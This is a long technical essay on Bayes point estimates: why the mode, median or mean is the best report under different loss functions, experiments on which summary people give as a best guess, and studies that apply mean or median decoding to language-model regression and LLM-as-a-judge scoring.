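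Textbooks often present the mode as the limit of Bayes estimates in this way without requiring a single peak. Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, constructed a continuous density for which the claim fails. Its one highest point is a sharp spike of height 1 at 0. It also has a flat-topped bump near every positive whole number. The bump near n has a height of 1 − 1/2ⁿ and a width of about 1/2ⁿ, so the bumps get narrower as their height approaches that of the spike.

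An interval 1/16 wide centred on the spike holds a probability of about 0.052, because the density falls steeply on both sides. The same interval placed over the bump near 4 holds about 0.058, because that bump is nearly as tall as the spike and stays flat across the interval. For an interval 1/64 wide, the best place is the bump near 6. As the tolerance shrinks, the best report keeps moving farther from the mode. *Maximum a Posteriori State Path Estimation* (2014) makes a weaker claim, that if the reports settle on a value, that value is a maximum of the density. This example is compatible with that claim because the reports never settle.

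A posterior like this is unlikely to arise in practice, and Bassett and Deride recover the textbook result by adding a condition on the density's level sets, the sets of values where the density is above a given height. The example still shows what the shorter argument leaves out. The probability in a small interval around any fixed point is roughly the density times the width, but how small the interval must be for this to hold can differ from point to point.

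### Credit that fades with distance

A sharp tolerance treats a miss of 0.99w as perfect and a miss of 1.01w as worthless. Brainard and Freeman (1997), in *Bayesian color constancy*, proposed a smoother version, which they call the local mass loss. For a single quantity and a miss of d, the credit is

exp(−(d/w)²),

where w now sets how quickly the credit fades. A miss much smaller than w earns almost full credit, and all misses much larger than w earn almost nothing. Freeman and Brainard (1995), in *Bayesian Decision Theory, the Maximum Local Mass Estimate, and Color Constancy*, an earlier conference version, note that Yuille and Bülthoff had suggested the same loss independently.

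Brainard and Freeman, who were working on vision, justified the loss with the example of catching a ball. A small error in judging the ball's speed doesn't stop anyone catching it, and once the error is large enough to cause a miss, a larger one makes no difference. They argued that zero-one loss is wrong to penalize the small errors, and that squared loss is wrong to keep increasing the penalty after the error is large enough to cause a miss.

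Their test problem was recovering the colour of a surface under unknown lighting. The light that reaches the eye depends on the surface multiplied by the lighting, so many combinations fit the same image. They illustrated this with two unknown numbers between 0 and 4, with all values equally likely beforehand. A noisy measurement of their product gives 1. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) all fit perfectly and have the same posterior density, so the mode is a curve of pairs and gives no single answer. The posterior mean is about (1.3, 1.3), whose product is 1.69, a strange answer when the measurement was 1.

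The local mass estimate is (1, 1). Changing the second number by 0.1 changes the product by 0.4 at (4, 0.25), but by only 0.1 at (1, 1). More of the pairs near (1, 1) therefore fit the measurement reasonably well, and an estimate there has the best chance of being approximately right. The mode doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the height of the density at each point, not on how much probability surrounds that point.

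Brainard and Freeman then simulated scenes of eight randomly chosen surfaces under one light and tried to recover the light. Of the six methods they compared, the local mass estimates were closest to the true light. Estimates based on the mode got the colour roughly right but were consistently too bright. Both methods assumed the same probability distributions that the scenes were drawn from, so the difference between them came from the choice of loss.

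The width w matters as much as the shape of the curve. Brainard and Freeman set it at about 3% of the prior standard deviation, so only very close misses earn much credit. In the intruder example, if reports must be whole numbers, the best report is 0 until w reaches about 1.5 machines, and then it becomes 1. When w is much larger than every possible miss, the lost credit is close to (d/w)². This is squared loss divided by a constant, so the best report approaches the mean of 2.75. Smooth near-miss credit therefore ignores the ten-machine case only while w is small compared with the distance to it.

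At the other extreme, a very small w brings the report back to the mode. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, prove this for a broad family of smooth credit curves and for single-peaked densities with bounded height and steepness. They needed the result to test whether people's forecasts were modes. A smooth curve suits that test better than a sharp tolerance, which provides no useful slope because a tiny change in the report almost never changes the credit for a given outcome.

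### No loss function has the mode as its best report

All these results use a series of different losses to approach the mode. Statisticians call a summary elicitable if a single loss is strictly consistent for it, as squared loss is for the mean.

The mode is elicitable for quantities with separate possible values, because zero-one loss is strictly consistent for it. For continuous quantities, Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that no strictly consistent loss exists if the posterior may be any density with one highest point. The proof relies on very thin spikes. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and 0.1% of the probability is then moved into an interval 0.001 wide around 7. The density in that interval is now about ten times as high as elsewhere, so it contains the mode, but a sample of 100 draws has a 90% chance of including nothing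 from the spike. An expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so 0.1% of the probability can hardly affect it.

This left open whether a suitable loss exists for better-behaved posteriors, such as those with a single peak. Most applied work assumes something like a single peak, which rules out a mode in a spike far from most of the probability. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) used a different proof to show that no loss makes the mode the unique best report for every continuous posterior with exactly one peak.

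Their argument assumes that such a loss exists and compares two reports, say 3 and 5. If a density is almost flat between 0 and 10, with a very slight peak at 3, the report of 3 must have the lower expected loss. If the peak is at 5 instead, the report of 5 must have the lower expected loss. As the peak shrinks, both densities approach the same flat density, so the two reports must have the same average loss over true values between 0 and 10.

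The same reasoning works for a flat density between 0 and 11. Subtracting one result from the other shows that reports of 3 and 5 have the same average loss over true values between 10 and 11. The intervals can have any ends that enclose both reports, so 3 and 5 must have the same loss for essentially every true value below 3 or above 5.

The numbers 3 and 5 were arbitrary too, so for any given true value, all reports that are too low have the same loss, and all reports that are too high have the same loss. We can compare these two losses using densities that are almost flat between 3 and 5, where a report of 3 is always too low and a report of 5 is always too high. Moving the slight peak from one end to the other again forces their average losses to be equal. The loss therefore can't depend on the report, except when the report is exactly right. For a continuous quantity, an exactly right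 report has probability zero, so every report has the same expected loss, which contradicts the assumption. For a quantity with separate values, exact hits have positive probability, and zero-one loss depends only on whether the report is an exact hit.

Like the mode, the variance has no strictly consistent loss, but a forecaster can report the mean of Y and the mean of Y², each scored with a suitable loss, and anyone can compute the variance from them. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) shows that no finite list of numbers makes this possible for the mode. The result allows only summaries defined by some average being zero, as the mean is the value at which the average error is zero. Without such a restriction, a forecaster could encode the whole distribution in the digits of one number.

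The proof uses a density made of many separate bumps. Each summary on the list gives one equation that the heights of the bumps must satisfy. If there are more bumps than equations, the heights can be changed to make a different bump the tallest while keeping every summary the same, which gives two distributions with the same summaries but different modes. The result covers densities with one highest point and possibly some lower peaks. Dearborn and Frongillo left the single-peaked case open, and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler later answered it only for direct elicitation.

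The limit argument still allows a practical substitute for the mode. For a fixed tolerance, the midpoint of the most probable interval is the best guess under an actual loss function, and when the tolerance is small, it is usually close to the mode. However, finding that interval from samples requires a great deal of data when the tolerance is small.

Dearborn and Frongillo repeated a test of Heinrich's that shows how bad the estimate can be. They drew 10,000 values from a density with a narrow peak near −2 and a broader, slightly lower one near 2, and looked for the interval that contained the most draws. With a tolerance of 0.1 either way, the right interval is the one near −2. In 1,000 repetitions, the interval they found was closer to the wrong peak 553 times. When they reduced the tolerance to 0.001, this happened 569 times.

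The failure occurs because the expected counts at the two peaks differ by less than their chance variation. Of the 10,000 draws, the best interval at the narrow peak should contain about 408 and the best one at the broad peak about 399, but chance alone shifts each count by about 20. The broad peak also has more intervals that are nearly as good as its best one, so it is more likely that one of them will get an unusually high count by chance.

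With a tolerance of 0.5, every repetition ended up near 2. Dearborn and Frongillo list −1.98 as the correct midpoint at this tolerance too, but the interval around 2 holds more probability (0.196) than the one around −1.98 (0.177). So the repetitions found the best report for their tolerance, but the tolerance was too wide for that report to be near the mode.

### How grouping changes the most probable answer

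Like tolerance, the wording of a question determines which answers count as the same, so it can change which answer is most probable. The monitoring system's most probable answer is 0 when an operator asks for a number, but "yes", at 0.60, when the operator asks whether the intruder controls anything. If the choices are "none", "one to three" and "more than three", the first two tie at 0.40.

The answers "0" and "yes" are both correct Bayes estimates, each for its own question. Zero-one loss on the number treats 1 and 10 as different answers, so each must be more probable than 0 on its own to beat it. Zero-one loss on the yes-or-no question adds their probabilities, because both count as "yes". Splitting or merging options can therefore change which answer wins without any new evidence.

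The median is more stable, because merging neighbouring values never moves it into a different group. The median number of machines is 1. When the values are merged, the median falls in "yes" in one table and in "one to three" in another, and both groups include 1.

Grouping also affects majority votes over a language model's samples. When the answer is a continuous quantity, 100 samples may contain few exact repeats, so somebody has to round them before counting. The rounding width then works much like a tolerance, and changing it can change which answer wins.

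### How the scale moves the mode of a continuous quantity

*An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation* (2024) treats the most probable value of a discrete quantity and the density peak of a continuous one as entirely separate estimators, although both are called MAP. One good reason to separate them is that a change of scale affects them differently. Squaring the numbers of machines would leave every probability unchanged, and an untouched network would still be the most probable case. A density is probability per unit, so changing the units unevenly changes which value has the highest density.

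Failure rates show how large the effect can be. Engineers often describe an uncertain rate with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed. Suppose the median rate is one failure in a million hours and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 2. The central 95% interval then runs from about one failure in 50 million hours to one in 20,000 hours.

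Write m for the logarithm of the median and s for the standard deviation of 2. The logarithm of the density at a rate y is, up to a constant,

−ln y − (ln y − m)² / (2s²).

The density is largest when ln y = m − s², so the mode is the median multiplied by exp(−4), or about 1.8 in 100 million. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(s²/2) = exp(2), or about 7.4 in a million, which is about 400 times the mode.

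On the logarithmic scale, the density is an ordinary bell curve. The first term, −ln y, disappears, so the peak is at m, which converts back to one in a million. The mode now equals the median, although the evidence is the same.

| Report | Failures per hour | Chance that the true rate is higher | Chance of being within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode of the rate | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% | 4% |
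| Median, and mode of the logarithm | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% | 27% |
| Mean of the rate | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% | 17% |

The reasoner is 98% sure that the true failure rate is higher than the "most probable" value, which falls just below the central 95% range.

The two modes differ because they correspond to different kinds of shrinking tolerance. A fixed tolerance, such as one failure per billion hours either way, spans a much larger proportion of a low rate than of a high one, which favors low rates. If the tolerance is a fixed ratio, such as a factor of two, the best report is one in a million, even as the ratio approaches 1. When rates might differ by a factor of thousands, a ratio is usually more sensible, because an error of one in a billion is trivial for a rate of one in 20,000 but serious for a rate of one in 50 million.

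The lower figure is also the best report under absolute percentage error. Gneiting shows that the best report under this loss is the median of a reweighted distribution, made by dividing the density at each value by that value and rescaling. For a lognormal quantity, that median is exactly the mode of the original distribution, 1.8 in 100 million.

The median is the same on both scales, but the mean is not. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives one in a million, while averaging the rates gives 7.4 in a million. The intended use determines which average to take here. If a fleet of identical machines shares this uncertain rate and runs for a million hours in total, the expected number of failures is 7.4. Multiplying the hours by the median would give 1, and by the mode of the rate, 0.018.

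## Which number people give when asked for a best guess

People write most of the text that language models learn from, grade many of the models' answers and read their reports, so it matters which summary of a probability distribution people have in mind when they give or ask for a best guess. We can't tell from a single guess which one they used, because the guess depends on both their probabilities and their loss function. Most experimenters therefore supply the probabilities, so that only the loss function is unknown.

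### Predictions under a stated cost

Peterson and Miller also fixed the loss in an early probability-learning experiment, *Mode, median, and mean as optimal strategies* (1964). Participants predicted values from a skewed distribution under three loss schedules. The best prediction was the mode under one schedule, the median under another and the mean under the third. Participants did well when the best prediction was the mode or the median, but when it was the mean, their predictions drifted towards the median.

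Because this design fixes both the probabilities and the penalties for error, it tests whether people can find the best report, but gives little evidence of which report they would choose unprompted. It also doesn't explain the drift. Participants may have given large errors less weight than the penalty schedule did. They may also have misjudged the mean, which depends heavily on rare extreme values that a learner has seen only a few times.

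*Intuitive Bayesian Point Estimation* (1970) describes a similar test using normal distributions and linear and quadratic losses. On average, people's estimates were quite close to the best ones. But the mode, median and mean of a normal distribution are equal, so this result can't show which one people use.

### Predictions when nobody states a cost

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, deliberately left the loss unspecified. In four of his 16 studies, he showed each of about 250 online workers a chart of past outcomes and asked them to predict the next one. He paid for attention but not for accuracy, because any rule for rewarding accuracy would have favoured a particular summary.

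| What participants predicted | Mode | Median | Mean | Share within 0.5 of a mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted petals on the next flower (0 to 5) | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 68% |
| Departure time of the next flight | 6:10 | 6:13 | 6:18 | 41% |
| Lunches a colleague buys per week (0 to 5) | 0 and 5 | 2 | 2.43 | 61% |
| Stars in the next product review (1 to 5) | 5 | 4 | 3.91 | 63% |

On the lunch question, about three in five people chose one end of the scale or the other, even though the median and the mean were both near the middle.

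People don't seem to predict the mode out of confusion. In the lunch study, 70% of those who got three arithmetic questions right predicted a mode, compared with 33% of those who got none right, although only 15 people were in the second group. Participants also favored the mode when they didn't have to work it out themselves. When they chose between three models that gave the mode, the median and the mean of the flower distribution, 61% picked the model that gave the mode, 26% the median and 13% the mean.

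The wording may still have affected people's answers, since "How many spotted petals do you predict the next flower will have?" could easily sound like a request for the most likely number. Dietvorst accepts that participants may have understood it that way. If they did, the results reflect how people interpret the question as much as how they feel about errors.

### How little it takes to prefer the mode

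A person who reports the mode may still care about the size of a miss, not only about being exactly right. Dietvorst illustrates this with a loss of e^α, where e is the size of the miss. This is squared loss when α is 2 and absolute loss when α is 1, and it approaches zero-one loss as α falls towards zero. When α is between 0 and 1, each further unit of error adds less loss than the one before, which Dietvorst calls diminishing sensitivity to error.

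The mode is the best prediction of the next product review for any α below about 0.94, so the loss needs to differ only slightly from absolute loss. The thresholds are 0.80 for the flight, 0.585 for the lunches and 0.224 for the flower. In the intruder example, the threshold is about 0.75, so an operator with only mildly diminishing sensitivity would still want to hear "0".

When the possible values are separate, diminishing sensitivity also makes one of them the best value to report, because only a possible value can be exactly right and the first unit of error adds the most loss. Dietvorst tested this with a restaurant critic's ratings. When all the past ratings were whole numbers of stars, 95% of participants predicted a whole number. When he shifted the same ratings by half a star, 86% predicted a rating ending in a half. The means were 3.5 and 3 stars, respectively, so anyone reporting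 the mean would have chosen a rating that the critic had never given.

He also asked people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how happy they would be with errors of different sizes. For the flower, average happiness fell by 2.30 points between an exact prediction and a miss of one petal, and by at most 0.95 for each further petal. For a bet on a die, it fell by 5.25 points at the first step and by at most 0.20 at each later one. The die result probably reflects how bets work more than how people judge estimates, since a bet on 1 loses whether the die lands on 2 or 6. The flower ratings are better evidence. In those, 69% of participants lowered their rating at more than one step, so most of them did distinguish between wrong answers.

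### Which forecasting model people choose

In the last group of studies in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, participants watched two models make a series of predictions, then picked one to determine their bonus. In one study, the first model was exactly right eight times out of nine and missed by 9 once, while the second missed by 1 eight times and by 8 once. The second has the lower average squared error, but 87% of participants chose the first. In a study that paid by squared error, 87% also made the equivalent choice, which cost them about 6 cents on average.

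In both studies, the model most people chose also had the smaller average miss, 1.0 against 1.8 in the first and 2.3 against 3.2 in the second. Absolute loss therefore explains these large majorities as well as diminishing sensitivity does, though the choices are still evidence against squared loss.

A further study separated those two. One group of participants saw a model that was always off by one, and another group saw a model that was exactly right half the time and off by two otherwise. Both models were off by one on average, and relying on either paid an average bonus of 90 cents. Participants could instead rely on their own predictions, which were off by 1.77 on average. In the group shown the sometimes-right model, 51% chose to rely on it, compared with 36% in the group shown the always-off-by-one model. This is the cleanest evidence in the series that people will accept larger errors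 in return for a chance of being exactly right, though the effect of 15 percentage points is much smaller than the headline majorities. Ordinary caution about money would have favored the always-off-by-one model, which guaranteed the 90 cents.

People don't always prefer the sometimes-right model. When it was exact in only two rounds out of ten and missed by 4 or 8 in the rest, 92% of participants preferred a model that was always off by one. Caution about money may have contributed, because the always-off-by-one model paid a guaranteed 80 cents and the other paid either $1 or 75 cents.

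A single curve is hard to fit to all of these results. Choosing the rarely exact model would require α below 0.128, and predicting the flower's mode requires α below 0.224. If the same loss applied to both tasks, and the two groups of participants were alike, about 60% of people would have an α in the narrow band between those figures. More plausibly, people use one standard when they make a prediction and a more forgiving one when they judge a record of errors. Dietvorst doesn't claim that the power curve is the true one, and he reports wide variation between people and between tasks.

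### What aimed movements reveal

A person reaching for a target also has to choose a point under uncertainty, without being asked a question in words. In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert used an aiming task to infer a loss function from people's behaviour. Eight people aimed a virtual pea-shooter at a line without seeing their own arm, while the experimenters controlled how skewed the errors were. Participants could aim so as to make many small errors and an occasional very large one, or many medium-sized errors.

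The inference works because each loss function leads to a different response to skew. Someone who minimizes squared error keeps the average landing point on the target however skewed the errors are, while someone who minimizes absolute error keeps the median there, so the average moves as the skew changes. Körding and Wolpert found that the implied loss rose roughly with the square of the error for small errors, but more slowly for large ones.

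*Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks* reports a similar pattern in a tracking task with 24 people, whose adjustments generally fell between the predictions of absolute and squared loss. Three more flexible curves fitted better than either, with no significant differences among the three. One was a power curve, which rises without limit. Another was an upside-down bell curve, which flattens out for large errors and has the same shape as Brainard and Freeman's local mass loss. The data therefore don't show whether very large errors keep getting worse or all count about the same, which is the most important question in cases like the ten-machine one.

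*Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues, 2017) showed that feedback alone can change whether people use the mean or the mode. Participants reached for a target while a hidden cursor, which stood for their hand, shifted sideways by a random amount from a skewed distribution. Those who saw how far the cursor had missed learned to correct for the mean shift. Those who knew only whether it had hit corrected for the mode, which gave them the most hits.

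Participants who received both kinds of feedback still corrected for the mean. They kept missing the target, although each hit earned them a pleasant sound and a small payment. In the first of the two experiments, with 2,000 reaches per person, the average correction was within about 1 mm of the correction that minimizes squared error. Rewarding exact hits therefore doesn't always lead people to choose the mode, at least when they can also see the size of their misses.

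### Professional forecasters and their own probabilities

In all these experiments, the researcher controlled the distribution. Professional forecasters form their own, so researchers have to ask them for it. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for a single prediction of growth and of inflation, and for the probability that each will fall within various ranges. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) compares the two answers.

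Most of the single predictions were quite close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. Those that differed tended to be more favourable about the economy than the distribution's mean, median or mode.

This design can reveal when a forecaster's single number doesn't match their stated probabilities, which an accuracy record alone can't do. It is weaker at telling the three summaries apart. Probabilities for ranges show which range contains the median but not where the median lies within it, and when a distribution is nearly symmetrical, the three summaries are too close together to distinguish.

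The comparison also doesn't explain the favourable lean. Under the quantile rule, a forecaster should predict growth above the median if underestimating it is worse for them than overestimating it, and inflation below the median if overestimating it is worse. Both could be true of a forecaster whose clients dislike gloomy predictions. Alternatively, forecasters may revise the single number more often than the probabilities, but that would produce a favourable gap only when recent news had been good.

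Dietvorst ran two similar studies in which members of the public made a prediction on a seven-point scale and gave their own probability for each point. They were most likely to predict the mode of their own distribution. The mode is easy to see on a seven-point scale because it has the tallest bar, whereas growth can take any value and has no such obvious candidate.

The forecaster's occupation may matter as well as the scale. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that ordinary people's predictions of their own income looked most like modes, while Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US output looked most like means.

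### Whether the results conflict

No single loss function fits all of these results. Dietvorst's participants behaved as if α were below 1, while people in the pea-shooter and tracking experiments behaved as if it were between 1 and 2. The tasks differ enough to account for this. Dietvorst's participants made one prediction, mostly of a whole number, with no feedback, while people aiming at a target made hundreds or thousands of attempts and, in most groups, saw the size of each miss. With so many differences, comparing the experiments can't show which one matters. Only Cashaback and colleagues changed the feedback while keeping the noise the same, and that change alone moved people from the mean to the mode.

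A smaller disagreement remains among the movement experiments. Cashaback and colleagues found that loss was approximately squared, but in the pea-shooter and tracking experiments large errors counted for less than squared loss implies. Cashaback and colleagues suggest that the loss may depend partly on the task.

Researchers often compare people's guesses with an average and call the difference a bias. Dietvorst's example is a 1978 study in which students predicted that they would live ten years longer than average, which its author interpreted as a self-serving belief. In the United States in 2015, the mean age at death was 78.9 and the most common age was 87. A student who reported the mode of a similar distribution would seem about eight years too optimistic without being wrong. The 2015 figures only indicate how large this effect could be, not what the students believed in 1978.

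A researcher can measure people's beliefs by asking for probabilities directly or by paying for guesses under a known loss function. By the quantile rule, repeating the question with different relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates recovers different quantiles of a person's beliefs. This method assumes that people choose the guess that maximizes their expected payment, but most participants in the squared-error study gave up part of their expected bonus.

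## Language model experiments that change only how the answer is chosen

A person's guess depends on both their beliefs and their loss function, but a researcher can separate the two in a language model. The researcher stores the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, then computes the mode, median and mean from them. If one of these scores better than another, the model's knowledge can't explain the difference, because all three come from the same probabilities.

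### Regression-aware inference

Most software takes a model's most probable output whatever the task. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that this is the right choice only for exact-match scoring, also called zero-one loss. In their example, a model predicts the star rating for a short keyboard review. It gives 1 star a probability of 0.3, 3 stars 0.3 and 5 stars 0.4. The mode, or most probable rating, is 5. If the penalty is the number of stars by which the prediction misses, the best prediction is the median, 3, which has an expected miss of 1.4 stars, compared with 1.8 for the mode. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the mean, 3.2.

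Their method, regression-aware inference, takes its name from regression, the statistical term for predicting a number. It has three steps.

1. Put the same question to the model several times and sample an answer each time. The main experiments used 16 samples.
2. Convert each answer from text to a number. A reply that contains no number needs a default value, such as 0, though good models nearly always gave a number.
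3. Compute the summary that suits the score: the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error.

The mean is also the best value to report for one common ranking score, which checks whether items with higher true ratings get higher predictions and weights each mistake by the gap between the two ratings. The procedure does not retrain the model.

Lukasik and colleagues weighted each sample by a power of its probability, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature (to 1/4 in the main experiments). For the keyboard review, this would change the probabilities to about 0.19, 0.19 and 0.61. The median would then be 5, the same as the mode, and the mean would rise from 3.2 to 3.8. The experiments therefore compared the mode with the mean or median of a sharpened distribution, which are usually closer to the mode than those of the original distribution. Sharpening would be unnecessary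 if the probabilities were accurate, but they found that it helped when the probabilities were imperfect and there were few samples.

The experiments used three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model family from 2023, and 1,500 examples from each of two datasets. In one, the task is to rate how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. In the other, it is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review. The table gives the root mean squared error for similarity and the mean absolute error, in stars, for reviews.

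| Model size | Similarity, greedy decoding | Similarity, mean | Reviews, greedy decoding | Reviews, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| Middle | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| Largest | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

The improvements are consistent but small, between 1% and 5%, and smallest for the largest model. Lukasik and colleagues note that larger models sometimes spread their probability less widely, and the mode, median and mean of a narrow distribution are nearly the same. Using a bigger model helped far more than using a better summary of the distribution.

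When the possible answers lie in a short range, a researcher can look up the probability of each value on a grid instead of sampling. With FLAN-T5, an older family of Google models, a grid of 11 values beat greedy decoding for two model sizes but did slightly worse for the largest. The largest model's error was 0.741 with the grid, 0.713 with greedy decoding, and 0.676 with sampling. One suggested explanation is that sampling finds the regions where the model assigns most of the probability, which a fixed grid can miss.

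### Training a model for its mean

A model's mean can be poor because nothing in its training rewarded a good mean. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct score is 1, the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability is on 2 or on 5.

*Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) builds the Bayes estimate into training. Its method, RAFT, computes the mean of the model's distribution over the possible scores and penalizes the squared gap between that mean and the correct score. When the correct score is 1, probability on 5 now adds more to the penalty than the same probability on 2.

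The RAFT loss depends only on the mean of the model's probabilities, so after training, the mean may be accurate while the mode, the median and the apparent uncertainty are meaningless. For example, if the correct score is 3, a model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has a loss of zero, just like a model that is certain of 3.

*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) extends the method to models that write an assessment before giving a score from 1 to 5. Its loss adds the squared error of the mean to the cross-entropy loss on the written text and score. The first stage of training uses assessments written by GPT-4. The second starts again from the original model and uses assessments written by the first-stage model, paired with the original correct scores. This prepares the model for deployment, when it has to base its score on its own assessment rather than GPT-4's.

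Two of the experimental results differ only in the choice of summary. The table shows the correlation between a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's scores and reference scores, averaged over four test sets.

| Training | Written assessment | Reported score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Mean | 0.247 |
| Cross-entropy | No | Decoded score | 0.488 |
| RAFT | No | Mean | 0.623 |
| Cross-entropy, second stage | Yes | Decoded score | 0.521 |
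| Cross-entropy, second stage | Yes | Mean | 0.617 |
| TRACT | Yes | Mean | 0.650 |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same trained model. Reporting the mean instead of the decoded score raised the correlation by 0.096. Training for the mean as well, as TRACT does, added another 0.033, so most of TRACT's improvement over the fourth row needed no change in training. But taking the mean did little for the model in the first row, which had never learned the scoring task.

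These figures show that the mean put the answers in a better order and spaced them better, but not that it was closer to the right score, since adding one point to every score wouldn't change the correlation.

Chiang and colleagues also tried averaging the scores from several assessments of the same answer. The model with ordinary training and decoded scores improved steadily as more assessments were averaged. TRACT hardly changed, but it did better with one assessment than the ordinary model did with several. This is probably because averaging decoded scores approaches the mean only gradually, while TRACT computes a mean even from a single assessment.

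### Mean against mode in model grading

Developers use language models to grade the output of other language models, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge usually scores in whole numbers, and the software keeps the most probable score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the mean of the judge's score distribution would agree better with human preferences.

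The test data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. In the simplest setting, called pointwise, the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the higher score wins. The judge gets one point if the better answer wins and half a point for a tie. The percentages below are for RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs.

| Judge | Mode | Mean | Mode after written reasoning | Mean after written reasoning |
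|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

Across the study, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered four judges, three ways of asking, prompts with and without written reasoning, the four parts of RewardBench, and a second dataset, MT-Bench. The comparisons share judges and questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 independent trials. Many individual differences are also too small to be statistically clear. The pointwise gains are the most convincing because they are large and appear for every judge. When GPT-4o ranked whole lists of answers, the mode and the mean were about equally accurate.

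### How much of the gain comes from fewer ties

The mode often gives both answers the same score. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those pairs, the answer with the higher mean was correct 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. A tie counts as 50% correct, so using the mean to break ties adds 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 percentage points, to GPT-4o's accuracy and 0.35 × 19, or 6.7 points, to Llama's. Using the mean for all pairs added 4.0 and 7.1 points, so nearly all of its advantage came from the ties. Wang and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally accurate on the other pairs.

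Rounding the mean to a whole number tests this further, because rounded means can also tie. The test was run on the 9-point scale and again on a 99-point scale.

| Method | GPT-4o, 9 points | Llama, 9 points | GPT-4o, 99 points | Llama, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0 | 72.2 | 81.7 | 72.0 |
| Rounded mean | 85.2 | 75.0 | 86.5 | 78.5 |
| Unrounded mean | 88.0 | 79.3 | 86.7 | 79.3 |

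On the 9-point scale, rounding removed 70% of the mean's advantage for GPT-4o and about 60% for Llama. On the 99-point scale it removed almost none, because the rounded means tied on only 3% and 7% of pairs. The finer scale didn't help the mode, which still tied on 20% and 24% of pairs. This may be because models put most of their probability on a few familiar numbers, such as 85 and 90, however many numbers the scale offers. So coarse units are only part of the mode's problem, because it also discards small differences in probability that carry information about which answer is better.

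Zero-one loss applies here to the comparison, since a judge either picks the right winner or doesn't, but the software takes the mode of each score separately. The result therefore doesn't contradict the rule that the mode is best under zero-one loss. If the two scores are treated as independent, the Bayes choice for the comparison is the answer more likely to get the higher score when one score is drawn at random from each distribution. Wang and colleagues also tested this rule, and its accuracy was 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, almost the same as the mean's. The mean works here because it usually picks the same winner as this rule.

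An experiment with paired prompts found the same effect without using a mean as the final answer. Language models that judge pairs of answers tend to favour one because of its position, so researchers ask twice, with the answers in both orders. Llama could choose the first answer, the second or a tie. When the software took the most probable verdict from each order and then combined the two, accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7%. When it averaged the two sets of probabilities before taking the most probable verdict, accuracy was 73.1%. Averaging first helps when the two orders give opposite verdicts, because the probabilities still show which verdict was stronger, while the verdicts alone cancel out.

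### A risk-averse grade

Two answers can have the same mean score even though one is much more likely to be bad. The risk-averse variant in the same study therefore lowers each mean by the lower semi-deviation, a measure of how far the score might fall below the mean. It is the square root of the average squared shortfall, where scores above the mean count as a shortfall of zero. An answer that certainly deserves 6 has a semi-deviation of zero and keeps its score. An answer that is equally likely to deserve 3 or 9 also has a mean of 6, but its semi-deviation is about 2.1, so its adjusted score is about 3.9.

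On RewardBench, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.1. A cruder version scores each answer by its first percentile, so even a 1% chance of a low score counts fully. It beat the mode in all four tests, by margins from 0.3 points (GPT-4o on RewardBench) to 7.3 points (Llama on MT-Bench), but never beat the ordinary mean.

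These effects are small, and the researchers chose the adjustment before anyone had measured how much the human raters disliked bad answers. The results suggest that the raters may penalize a serious flaw slightly more than a plain average does, but don't establish the right adjustment.

### Why written reasoning narrows the distribution

Asking a judge to explain itself before scoring made the mean less useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of pointwise scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. Removing the reasoning raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points with the mean, but by only 1.4 points with the mode.

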